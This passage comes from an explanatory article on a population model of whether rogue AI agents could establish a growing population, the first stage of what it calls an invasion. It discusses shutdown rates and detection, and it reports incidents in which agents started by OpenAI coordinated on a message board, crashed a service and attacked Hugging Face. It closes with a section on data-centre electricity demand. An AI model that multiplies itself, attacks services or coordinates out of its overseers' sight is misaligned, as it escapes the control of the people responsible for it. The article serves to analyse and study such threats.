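| 0.035 | 30% | About 21,000 |

In the last row, the most encouraging one, 15% of the agents are lost during each attempt instead of 10%. Shutting agents down somewhat faster could therefore raise the threshold by a factor of about 45, though more capable agents would lower it.

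Several assumptions make growth easier in the model than it might be in practice. Each success adds agents in proportion to the existing population, and computers never run short. If each success instead added a fixed number of agents, a large population would stop growing because its losses would rise with its size while its gains stayed fixed. In the model, a large population is also no easier to detect than a small one. At OpenAI, however, the agents' heavy activity crashed a service and set off an investigation, although OpenAI failed to grasp what the message board meant. The agents in the worked case also combine their efforts without interfering with each other, whereas those that attacked Hugging Face sometimes blocked each other's work.

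There is some evidence that agents do better in larger groups. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment in which success at reproducing software rose with the number of agents, up to 1,024. But OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, and neither kind of task involves adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled tests and measuring how their abilities change. They state that the model doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

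The attack on Hugging Face doesn't test the model either. The message board gained members quickly, but they were all agents that OpenAI had started for its own tests. When many of their runs ended on July 12, activity on the board fell.

Even if the model is right, it covers only whether agents could establish a growing population, which is the first stage of an invasion. It includes people only as a possible cause of agent losses and has no equation for the human population, so it can't predict whether people would decline, coexist with the agents or die out.

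### When the rival is a company

AI already competes with people for electricity on a large scale, but companies direct that competition. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. These figures cover both AI and ordinary computing, such as storing files and streaming video.

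Other customers can pay for data centres' electricity demand through their bills. PJM runs the power market for all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of securing generating capacity for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. This is resource competition in the ordinary sense, because nobody built the data centres to harm households.

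However, companies rather than AI agents decided to build those data centres and buy the electricity, so the demand is not evidence of how AI agents behave. Governments can regulate these companies in familiar ways, such as making them pay for new power lines or use less power during shortages. That would become harder if companies let agents decide how much power to buy, because regulators would then also need to understand the agents' decisions.
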